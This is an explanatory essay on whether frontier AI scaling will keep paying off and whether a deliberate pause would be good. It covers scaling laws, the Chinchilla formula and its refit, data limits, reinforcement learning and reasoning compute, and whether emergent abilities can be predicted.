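# Would a halt in frontier AI scaling be good, and will the gains from scaling stop?

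## Three ways in which scaling could halt

Scaling an AI model means making it more capable by training a larger version on more data with more computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their competitors have built their general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, largely in this way. Scaling raises the questions of whether the gains will continue and whether it would be good if they stopped.

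People who argue about either question often use "stop" for different events. Progress might stop because larger models no longer perform better, because nobody can supply the chips and electricity for them, or because someone decides not to build them. These events restrain different people and end in different ways, so an argument that holds for one can fail for another.

### What developers scale

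A model is a neural network, a program made of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called a weight or parameter, and the model's size is its number of parameters. Training consists of showing the network examples, measuring its mistakes and adjusting the parameters to reduce them. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A larger model needs more operations for each example, so training compute rises with both model size and the number of examples. The largest training runs probably use more than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the field by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

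Developers spend compute in three places. Most of the early gains came from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict what comes next in an immense collection of text and other data. Pretraining uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It produces a base model that has broad knowledge but needs further work before it makes a good assistant.

Part of that further work is reinforcement learning, in which the developer sets the model tasks and rewards the outputs that succeed. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so the developer can run many such tasks without paying people to judge the results. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, that over the past year the training stages after pretraining have begun to use as much compute as pretraining, and even more.

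The remaining place to add compute is inference, the engineers' term for using a trained model. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and each step uses compute. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and justified it at some length. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line and chose coffee beans.

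AI capability could keep improving even if training compute stopped growing. A developer could cancel every training run and still get better answers from its existing models by using more compute at the time of use to let them work longer. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvements that reach the same capability with less compute, could also raise capability. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI likely trained with less compute than GPT-4.5 but which outperforms it on a range of tests.

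### Loss and perplexity

The standard measure of pretraining is the loss, a model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, the error at that point is −ln *p*. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Lower is better for both.

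A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, the same as guessing among four equally likely tokens.

Some of OpenAI's real loss figures became public in November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published them in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He gave a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. If the logarithm is natural, that is a perplexity of 2.7 against 2.5, or a typical probability for the right token of 37% against 40%. Although the difference looks small, Pachocki associates GPT-3.5 with fluent conversation and GPT-4 with the productive use of chains of thought, on which later reasoning models depend. The numbers come from one test set, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed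 snapshot of company code, so they aren't comparable with losses that other laboratories have measured on other text.

Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, data and compute. The loss cannot fall to zero, because text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect reader. The part that no amount of scaling can remove is called the irreducible loss, and Pachocki does not know how large it is. According to Mint's *Explained*, a news summary of his post, he expects visible progress on perplexity to slow as models approach this limit, while each small gain corresponds to a larger leap in intelligence. This is a conjecture, but it shows that capability need not flatten when the loss curve does.

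Perplexity can also mislead by understating progress, because chain-of-thought reasoning raises capability a great deal without changing perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the measure covers only pretraining and so misses "at least half the picture."

### Plateau, input stall and pause

A plateau is a levelling off of capability while compute and data keep growing. In 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, how he would explain it if scaling stopped working before human-level intelligence. Amodei replied that developers might run out of data or compute, which he considered practical issues. He distinguished these from a plateau caused by a failure of the method itself, which he thought very unlikely. If every design that people tried reached a plateau, he would suspect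 the training objective. Next-word prediction gives most weight to whatever is common in the data, so the rare tokens on which a difficult program depends might get lost. Larger models could then keep improving at prediction without getting much better at programming.

Such a plateau would restrain every developer that relies on the same methods, without anyone deciding to impose it. It would end when somebody found a better method. Genewein and colleagues list the insufficiency of large pretrained networks as a possible obstacle, and continued research, up to and including a change of paradigm, as a response to it. Nobody can predict when such a discovery would come. The finder might also keep it secret, in which case the plateau would end for one company and continue for the others.

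An input stall begins when compute, data, power or money can no longer grow at the former rate, even though the method still works. Chip makers, electricity suppliers and investors who want revenue all contribute to a stall, but none of them decides on it as a whole. It restrains all developers, but a company with its own data centres and plenty of cash will feel it later than one that rents. A government can also deliberately cause a stall in a rival country by blocking exports of advanced chips to it.

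Shortages of this sort can be reversed by familiar means. Genewein and colleagues mention large-scale construction, more efficient hardware and software, and income from selling AI services, as well as synthetic data and simulation for a shortage of data. A stall in one input also would not stop all growth. They estimate that each year compute per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5, and better methods contribute a factor of about 3. Multiplied together and rounded down, these factors give tenfold yearly growth in what they call effective compute. If spending stopped growing, effective compute would still grow about 4.5-fold a year, provided that methods kept improving at the same rate with fewer new chips to test them on.

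A plateau and an input stall can be hard to tell apart from outside, because investment depends on results. If an expensive model disappoints, investors may withdraw and compute may stop growing, so capability and spending both level off. The OECD's "Progress stalls" scenario for 2030, which Bengio and colleagues reproduce, groups together diminishing returns, scarce computing resources, a drop in investment and a lack of breakthroughs. That grouping is too coarse for judging a halt, because more money could end an input stall but would be wasted on a plateau. It is reasonable for a planner who only wants to know what AI will be able to do in 2030.

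A pause is a deliberate stop in training more capable models, either by one company alone or by several in agreement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) discusses a scheme by the researchers Alaga and Schuett in which outside experts or the developers themselves test frontier models (those at or near the highest general capability so far) for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work and the others are told so that they can stop too. They resume only once they meet certain safety thresholds. Public pressure alone could enforce the scheme, or the developers could sign a contract. An agreement among competitors to stop work may raise antitrust concerns, but a company that stops entirely on its own is unlikely to break the rules against collusion.

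Governments could also impose a pause. Under the plan in *The Closing Window* (2026), states would prohibit training above a set amount of compute, monitor chips to make sure nobody used them for forbidden runs, restrict research that would make the limit ineffective, and check on one another. The plan restricts research because models improve through better algorithms as well as more compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that if a treaty limits only one of these, progress continues through the other. It also warns that if an existing model could do catastrophic harm in use, governments would have to control inference as well as training, and by more invasive means.

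A pause is in principle the easiest halt to reverse, because whoever ordered it can lift it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Lifting the pause would not restore the conditions of 2035, however, because compute would keep growing even if both sides honoured the agreement. A secret programme would therefore need less and less time to reach the 2035 frontier. Once the pause ended, developers could also immediately train on a much larger stock of chips. The capability they could quickly gain by doing so is called an overhang.

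### What one developer can choose

A plateau would slow every developer at once without any of them losing its position, but developers cannot choose to have one. If a single developer chooses to pause, the others can keep scaling.

On a plateau, the leader would still lose some of its lead, because the companies behind could keep improving until they drew level. But the leader's own caution would not let a rival overtake it, and that is the risk that deters developers from pausing voluntarily. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a race among developers who "wish, or claim to wish" to slow down and spend more on safety, but cannot because the others would overtake them. The qualification is fair because, as long as the race lasts, outsiders have no good way of telling a developer that would slow down if it could from one that merely finds it convenient to say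 so.

Critics of a moratorium apply the same reasoning to countries, arguing that each state gains by continuing while the others stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines this objection using game theory. If all the leading developers paused together, none would fall behind a rival, just as in a plateau. Unlike a plateau, however, a joint pause would require negotiation and monitoring, and any party could break it.

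This may be why an outside limit can appeal even to someone who builds these systems. When Patel asked about a shortage of data, Amodei guessed that it would not block progress, and added, "Maybe it would be better if it was." He did not elaborate, but he may have meant that a shortage would have restrained every company, whereas no company could hold back alone without falling behind.

### How the two questions bear on each other

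If the gains from scaling are about to stop on their own, a pause achieves little. Governments and companies would have to negotiate and police it to block models that nobody could have built anyway. This holds only if capability levels off before models become dangerous. If it levels off after models have learned to carry out serious cyberattacks unsupervised, an earlier pause would have made a difference. Nobody can count on the gains stopping in time, because researchers cannot reliably predict where diminishing returns will set in, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

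If the gains continue and are predictable, people can plan a pause. They can choose a level of capability they do not want to exceed without better safeguards, estimate how much compute would reach it, and stop short of that amount. Pachocki's proposal, for example, would have developers commit to limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross them only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Such proposals are often called pacing, since they aim to slow the advance enough for safety work to keep up.

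A model's abilities can be hard to predict even when its loss is predictable. Amodei told Patel that developers can sometimes forecast the loss to several significant figures, but that they found it very hard to say when a model would learn arithmetic or programming. He compared this to forecasting the weather, where it is easy to predict averages but hard to predict a particular day. Pachocki says much the same about OpenAI's record. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects further new capabilities once the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be, and OpenAI may not even be testing for them. The parties to a limit at 0.7 would therefore know exactly where the limit was but almost nothing about what they were giving up, which might be a means of attack, a medical discovery, or both.

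This ignorance supports opposite conclusions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues for setting the limit low and early because nobody knows how near the dangerous threshold is. Someone more impressed by the possible benefits can reply that a low limit forgoes discoveries that are just as hard to foresee. A low limit is also harder to defend in practice, because the wider the safety margin, the less its defenders can point to a particular danger just beyond the limit, and the more tempted developers are to cross it.

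## Training experiments: how loss falls with compute and data

An enormous training run can take months and is too expensive to repeat with different settings. A developer can instead train a series of increasingly large but still small models, then fit a curve to their losses to predict the loss of a much larger one. Researchers call such a series a scaling ladder. Most of the evidence on whether pretraining will keep improving with more compute comes from these ladders.

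Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, divide these experiments into four stages. Researchers choose the network designs, data and settings for each model size, train the models, measure each one's loss, and have a computer search for the curve that best fits the measurements. The curve is usually a power law: each time compute grows tenfold, the loss, or the part of it that compute can reduce, falls by the same fraction. This gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, which is easy to extend past the last measurement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, warns that the slope can differ from one range to another, so a power law that fits one set of runs may not hold outside their range.

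### Kaplan's power laws and Hoffmann's correction

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) was the first systematic study of this kind for language models. Most of the team, including Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI at the time. They trained transformers, the network design behind nearly all later language models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. Loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute, as long as neither of the other two was in short supply. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. Ten times the compute, used as efficiently as possible, multiplied it by about 0.89. The network's shape, such as whether it was deep or wide, had little effect on loss.

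These formulas set no lower limit on loss, so they implied that a large enough model could predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues knew that this could not be right. They also found that two of their formulas eventually contradicted each other, because the data in their recommended runs grew too slowly to reach the loss that the compute formula predicted. The contradiction arose at about 9 × 10²³ FLOP and a loss of about 1.7. They conjectured that a model at that point might have learned all the reliable information in text, although they called the numbers highly uncertain. Developers have since used more than a hundred times that much compute in a single run, and the recommendation to increase data so slowly, which had produced the contradiction, turned out to be bad advice.

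According to that advice, a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers built very large models and trained them on modest amounts of text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Google DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find how best to divide compute between model size and training data. In one of their methods, they fixed a compute budget and used it to train models of different sizes, with the larger models trained on less text. The loss was lowest at an intermediate size. They repeated this for nine budgets to see how the best size changed as compute grew. They concluded that developers should increase model size and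 data at roughly equal rates, so ten times the compute calls for a model about 3.2 times larger, trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

They then tested the conclusion directly, at full scale, by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

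Kaplan's team went wrong partly because it measured some losses too early. A training program adjusts a model's weights in large steps at first and in smaller ones later. The team used the same step schedule for every run and took the loss of shorter runs from intermediate points, before the steps had become small. These losses were too high, which skewed the comparison between model size and data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) mentions further causes found in later re-examinations, such as which parameters each team counted and how it tuned its small models. These problems affected the forecast for any particular budget, but not the finding that loss falls smoothly. A straight line on a graph can therefore reflect flaws in the training method as well as how models learn.

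### The formula and what it predicts

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in a formula with three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, since a network with N parameters cannot represent every pattern in the text. B/D^β is the loss added by limited training, since the model is trained on only D tokens and its weights are adjusted a finite number of times. The exponents α and β set how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the compute is roughly 6ND.

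The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its size penalty is 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34, or about 0.08, and its data penalty is 410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28, or about 0.16. Adding these to 1.69 gives a predicted loss of about 1.94.

With ten times the compute, split evenly between model size and data, the formula gives a loss of 1.86. With a hundred times it gives 1.81, and with a thousand times 1.78. The loss falls by about 0.07, 0.05 and 0.04 in these three steps, while each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Per unit of added compute, the step from ten to a hundred lowers the loss about one-fourteenth as much as the step from one to ten. Every tenfold increase removes about 29% of the remaining removable loss, so the curve has no point where it suddenly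 goes flat.

A curve of test scores against compute has to level off, whatever happens to the models' abilities, because no model can score above 100%. People sometimes describe such a curve as a wall. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) plots scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning against training compute and fits an S-shaped curve that levels off near 95%. Shukla is right that the last few points on a test take far more compute than the earlier ones. But he uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute, whereas in Hoffmann's formula it is the exponent for the number of parameters. When the number of parameters grows as the square root of compute, the corresponding exponent for compute is only about 0.17.

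If either model size or training data stops growing, the formula does limit how far increasing the other can reduce loss. If a developer never had more than 1.4 trillion tokens and trained on each only once, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of about 1.85. A developer with enough text could reach the same loss with about 16 times Chinchilla's compute, by increasing model size and data by the same factor.

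### Re-fitting the same runs

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) that the formula contradicted the rest of Hoffmann's results. Its constants imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, but the other two methods gave about 20, which is also roughly the ratio used to train Chinchilla. To find out why, they recovered the measurements from a published graph, where the position of each dot gave a model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They reconstructed 245 runs and fitted the formula again, leaving out five in which large models were trained on unusually little text.

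Two mistakes explained the mismatch. Hoffmann's team had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which shifts the data penalty by about 13% when D is a hundred billion. Their fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best constants, as the team later confirmed. The early stop made their margins of error far too small. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

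The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, which bring the best ratio of tokens to parameters back to about 20. The table applies both formulas to Chinchilla and extrapolates to hypothetical larger runs with the same ratio as Chinchilla.

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss, Besiroglu and colleagues |
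|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.78 | 1.86 |

Both teams used largely the same training runs, and at Chinchilla's own size their formulas differ by less than 2%. For a hundredfold increase in compute, the older formula gives a loss of 1.81, which is below the newer formula's floor. A developer who trusted the older formula could therefore budget for a loss that no amount of compute would reach if the newer one is right.

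The practical advice on balancing model size and data has held up better than the constants. Schaeffer and colleagues altered Hoffmann's analysis in various ways and found the advice robust. Many developers depart from it on purpose, however. Training on 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising the training loss on a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so a company with many users may prefer to train one for much longer. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the recommended amount. The corrected formula gives a loss of 1.93 for that model, only slightly above the 1.92 for an even split of the same compute.

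More recent work suggests that the problems with extrapolation are not limited to one faulty program. Mlodozeniec and Frei took four published ladders of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla runs and Meta's runs for Llama 3. They applied the standard fitting method to each, then searched for other constants that matched the measurements at least as well. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Some of this difference arose because the standard method failed to find the best fit, but a better search does not always remove it. On artificial data, estimates from two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

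### The forecast of GPT-4's loss

The strongest evidence for extrapolation comes from OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss on internal computer code kept out of the training data. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the training run began, without using any of the run's partial results. It fitted the curve L = aC^b + c, where L is loss, C is compute and c is the irreducible loss, to models trained by the same method with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the prediction was highly accurate.

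An extrapolation over four orders of magnitude is impressive, and OpenAI made the forecast before it had the result, rather than fitting a curve afterwards. But this is a single success that the company reported about itself, and a developer whose forecast failed would have less reason to publish it. OpenAI had also worked hard to make its training behave predictably at different scales, so the result shows what a careful developer can achieve when it keeps its methods fixed.

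Such a forecast can succeed even when rival curves disagree by factors of 14 or more, because the curves are so flat. Near Chinchilla's size, a 1% change in loss corresponds to a change of about 70% in compute on Hoffmann's constants, and to a larger one further along the curve. A forecast can therefore be very close on loss but far off on the compute needed to reach it. The error in compute matters more to anyone who wants to set a compute limit that keeps models from reaching a certain loss.

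### Repeated and synthetic data

Hoffmann's formula assumes that every token is new. When fresh text runs short, a developer can train on the same text again. Each complete pass is called an epoch. Developers already commonly repeat small, high-quality sources. For example, Chinchilla's training run covered Wikipedia 3.4 times.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to measure what repetition is worth. Up to four epochs, the loss was almost the same as with entirely new text. After that the value of each further pass declined, and eventually additional compute achieved nothing. They replaced D in the formula with an effective amount of data:

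D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R\* is a constant estimated at about 15. Four passes over a text are then worth about 3.7 times as much as one pass, and 16 passes about 10.6 times as much. Endless repetition would be worth at most about 16 times as much as one pass.

If we put this limit into Hoffmann's formula and assume an infinitely large model, the minimum loss from 1.4 trillion unique tokens falls from about 1.85 to about 1.76. The true minimum would be higher, because Muennighoff's team found that extra parameters also help less when the text is limited.

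Later work suggests that the limit depends on the training method. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how a developer with plenty of chips but little text should train a model. They penalised large weights about 30 times more heavily than usual, which reduces memorisation of the training text, and combined the predictions of several models. They estimated that these changes could match the results of their ordinary method with about a fifth of the data. But they used only 200 million tokens, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model is trained on, so the size of the saving at frontier scale is also an extrapolation.

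Developers can also have models write new training text, but the results depend heavily on how it is mixed with human-written text. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of a model on text from the previous one and found that rare content disappeared and quality fell. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept the original text and added the generated text to it, which stopped the deterioration. Developers have no reason to discard their human-written text, so the second experiment is closer to what they would do.

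In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang and colleagues compared mixtures of natural and synthetic text across more than a thousand models. Training entirely on web text that a model had rephrased was no faster than training on the original. When the data budget was large, a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds natural text reached the same loss five to ten times faster. Synthetic text is therefore a useful supplement, but these results don't support the idea that models could generate all of their own training data.

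### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning needs a different sort of curve. Researchers usually measure how often the model succeeds at a task, so the results have a ceiling of 100% before anyone runs an experiment. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, or hours of work by a single chip, to study its shape. They fitted an S-shaped curve in which success starts at the untrained rate, rises, and approaches a ceiling that the fit has to estimate:

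success = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and s sets how steeply the curve rises. The team fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and the second half followed it closely. This supports the curve, but extrapolating to twice the compute is a far easier test than OpenAI's ten-thousandfold extrapolation.

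Some changes to the training method only altered how quickly the model approached its performance ceiling, while others raised the ceiling itself. A larger starting model also had a higher ceiling, and it outperformed the smaller one with about a sixth of the compute. Each ceiling therefore applies only to a particular model trained in a particular way. A developer that reaches it can start again from a better base model, but must then pay for pretraining again.

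Developers can also let a trained model reason for longer. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) reports how o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, performed on a mathematics competition for able American school students. The model solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each. When it made 64 attempts and took the most common answer, it solved 83%. With 1,000 attempts and a separate program to rank them, it reached 93%. More compute kept raising the score, but the first gain of nine percentage points took 64 times as much compute.

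The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that both methods take a lot of compute to improve a model. In OpenAI's charts for o1, each tenfold increase in compute raises accuracy by roughly the same amount, but the gain is about half as large for reinforcement learning as for reasoning. Matching the gain from 100 times more reasoning compute would therefore take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Ord estimates that a gain as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

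He argues that reinforcement learning looked cheap because developers started with so little of it. When it makes up 1% of the training bill, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total more than five times larger. Longer reasoning raises the cost of every answer, whereas a company pays for pretraining once and spreads the cost over all its users.

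Ord's slopes come from a single early model on a single test, and OpenAI's charts do not show amounts on the compute axis. The experiments by Khatri's team also show that the slope isn't fixed, since better methods and larger models reach the same success rate with less compute. Ord's figure of a million is best read as an estimate of the compute needed if developers continue with the methods of 2024.

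A more serious reply is that prices are falling. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed test score has dropped by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, or 13 by another estimate. Some of that drop reflects competition among suppliers, so they put the fall in the underlying compute cost at a more cautious factor of 4 a year. Even at that rate, in three years 64 attempts would cost as much as one does now. They also think it plausible that developers already train the next generation of models on the output of reasoning models. A company that does this pays for the long reasoning once, and the new model may then find a good answer with less reasoning.

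Ord's argument holds up as a claim about cost if methods stay the same. If he is right, performance would still improve for anyone who could pay, so the likely result would be an input stall. Its timing would depend on whether falling prices and better methods outpaced the growth in required spending, which cannot be determined from experiments on o1.

### Beyond the fitted range

If a plateau began just above the largest model anyone has trained, smaller runs might not show any sign of it. Hoffmann and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in their own data. When they fitted separate lines to the smallest, middle and largest runs, the slopes differed, so a forecast based only on the small models would have been different. Their main analysis did not account for this curvature. Genewein and colleagues also regard scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range, but note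 known cases where simple ones fail. A break can also be favourable, as when a developer finds a better method and moves to a lower loss curve.

E is harder still to establish because nobody can train an infinitely large model on infinite text. Researchers have to infer this floor from how the loss curve bends toward it. On the corrected formula, E makes up about 92% of Chinchilla's loss, and the part that still changes with scale is small enough that a few unusual runs can affect the estimate. When Besiroglu and colleagues restored the five runs they had excluded, out of 245, their estimate of E rose from 1.82 to 1.89.

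Kaplan's team guessed a floor of 1.7 and Hoffmann's team found 1.69, but the two teams used different text and split it into tokens differently. The numbers therefore measure different things, and their closeness doesn't confirm either one. The floor also varies with the kind of text. Chinchilla needed about 0.34 bits to predict each byte of computer code and 0.67 for ordinary web pages.

An error in E, the loss floor, also changes how much progress a given improvement represents. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance to the floor is more meaningful than the loss itself. A model with a loss of 1.90 is 0.21 above the floor under Hoffmann's constants, but only 0.08 above it under the corrected ones. Lowering its loss by 0.04 would close about a fifth of the gap under Hoffmann's constants and half of it under the corrected ones.

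## Can capabilities be predicted from scale?

A developer can correctly forecast its next model's loss and still not know whether the model will be able to repair a program or plan a cyberattack. To predict this, researchers try to relate loss or training compute to scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Scores on some benchmarks rise almost as smoothly as loss falls, but on others, models of several sizes do no better than guessing and then a larger one does well. Such jumps are a serious problem for anyone who hopes to stop scaling just before a model gains a dangerous ability.

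### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As compute increases, scores stay near chance and then rise steeply. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would have predicted no improvement.

Arithmetic is the best-known case. The smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on sums with three-digit numbers, and the score jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Only the full-sized GPT-3, trained with more than ten times as much compute, could do sums with four or five digits. Google's LaMDA needed about 10²³ FLOP before its arithmetic improved, so the compute needed to learn addition differs between models. Wei and colleagues expected that better training data could lower such thresholds.

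Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is more instructive about whether gains from scaling will plateau. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it when given a single example. Its developers suspected that the network design or the training objective was to blame, and suggested building a different kind of model. But more scaling was enough to beat chance. Google's PaLM did so with the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times as much training compute.

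### Does the scoring rule cause the jump?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps come from how researchers mark the answers. Suppose the answer to a sum is five tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is then *p*⁵, which is 3% at *p* = 0.5, 17% at 0.7, 59% at 0.9 and 90% at 0.98. So *p* can improve steadily with scale while the share of fully correct answers stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

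The researchers tested this on four sizes of GPT-3. When they kept the same answers but counted how many tokens were wrong, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. They also wrote many more test questions and found that small models that had appeared to score zero did slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both of which give full marks or nothing. The researchers also produced sudden "abilities" in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

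Schaeffer and colleagues' formula assumes that tokens are independent. They admit this is untrue, but the formula's curves resemble the published ones. Wei's team had also considered the scoring rule. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on correct answers was already falling in small models whose scores were still close to random. They said this didn't make it possible to predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

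The scoring rule explains many of the reported jumps in ability, but later work has found some that a gentler rule does not remove. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. Some abilities appeared only once the loss fell below a certain level, even with continuous scores. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, reports sharp transitions during a single training run, both in the loss on individual examples and in the model's internal representations.

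Even where the scoring rule does explain the jump, users may still experience one. A program with one wrong token may not run, and an attacker who gets four steps out of five right may achieve nothing. All-or-nothing scoring is right for such purposes. A smoother measure is useful mainly as an early warning, because it can show improvement in models that still fail the task. To predict when models will succeed, a developer would also have to know what score on the smoother measure success requires.

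According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), some researchers call an ability emergent simply because nobody trained the model to have it. Such an ability can grow gradually over several generations of models and still surprise its developer if nobody thought to test for it.

### Forecasting the scores of stronger models

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, looked for a forecasting method that did not require training any models. They took 77 publicly available models from 21 families and compared their scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming and the like. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. A single general score accounted for nearly 80% of the differences between models, and three combined scores accounted for about 97%. They then used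 these three to predict how a model would do on a new task:

ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)) = a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the combined scores, and the constants are the values that best fit the known results. The logarithm on the left turns an S-shaped curve into a straight line. Within each family of models, the general score rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, but some families scored much higher than others with the same compute.

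The team fitted the formula to the 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and used it to predict the performance of the 30 larger ones. The predictions were accurate even on tasks that Wei's team had classed as emergent. With so many models on the graph, the apparent jump became a steep but continuous slope. Predictions from training compute alone were much worse. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them four months later on 20 newly collected models, including Meta's largest. The forecasts were still accurate, which is good evidence because the team could not have adjusted the formulas to suit those results.

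However, the method predicts some of a model's scores from its other scores, so somebody usually has to train the model first. It also needs a few weak models that do slightly better than chance on the task, because there is nothing to fit if every existing model fails completely.

A year later, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) was more pessimistic. It re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related scores to pretraining loss. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough to extrapolate. On the other 28, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend.

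Small changes to an experiment could also change the result. On CoQA, a question-answering test, one collection of training text looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured loss on computer code. Scores on a common-sense test rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another, which used some of the same training text but a different test setup.

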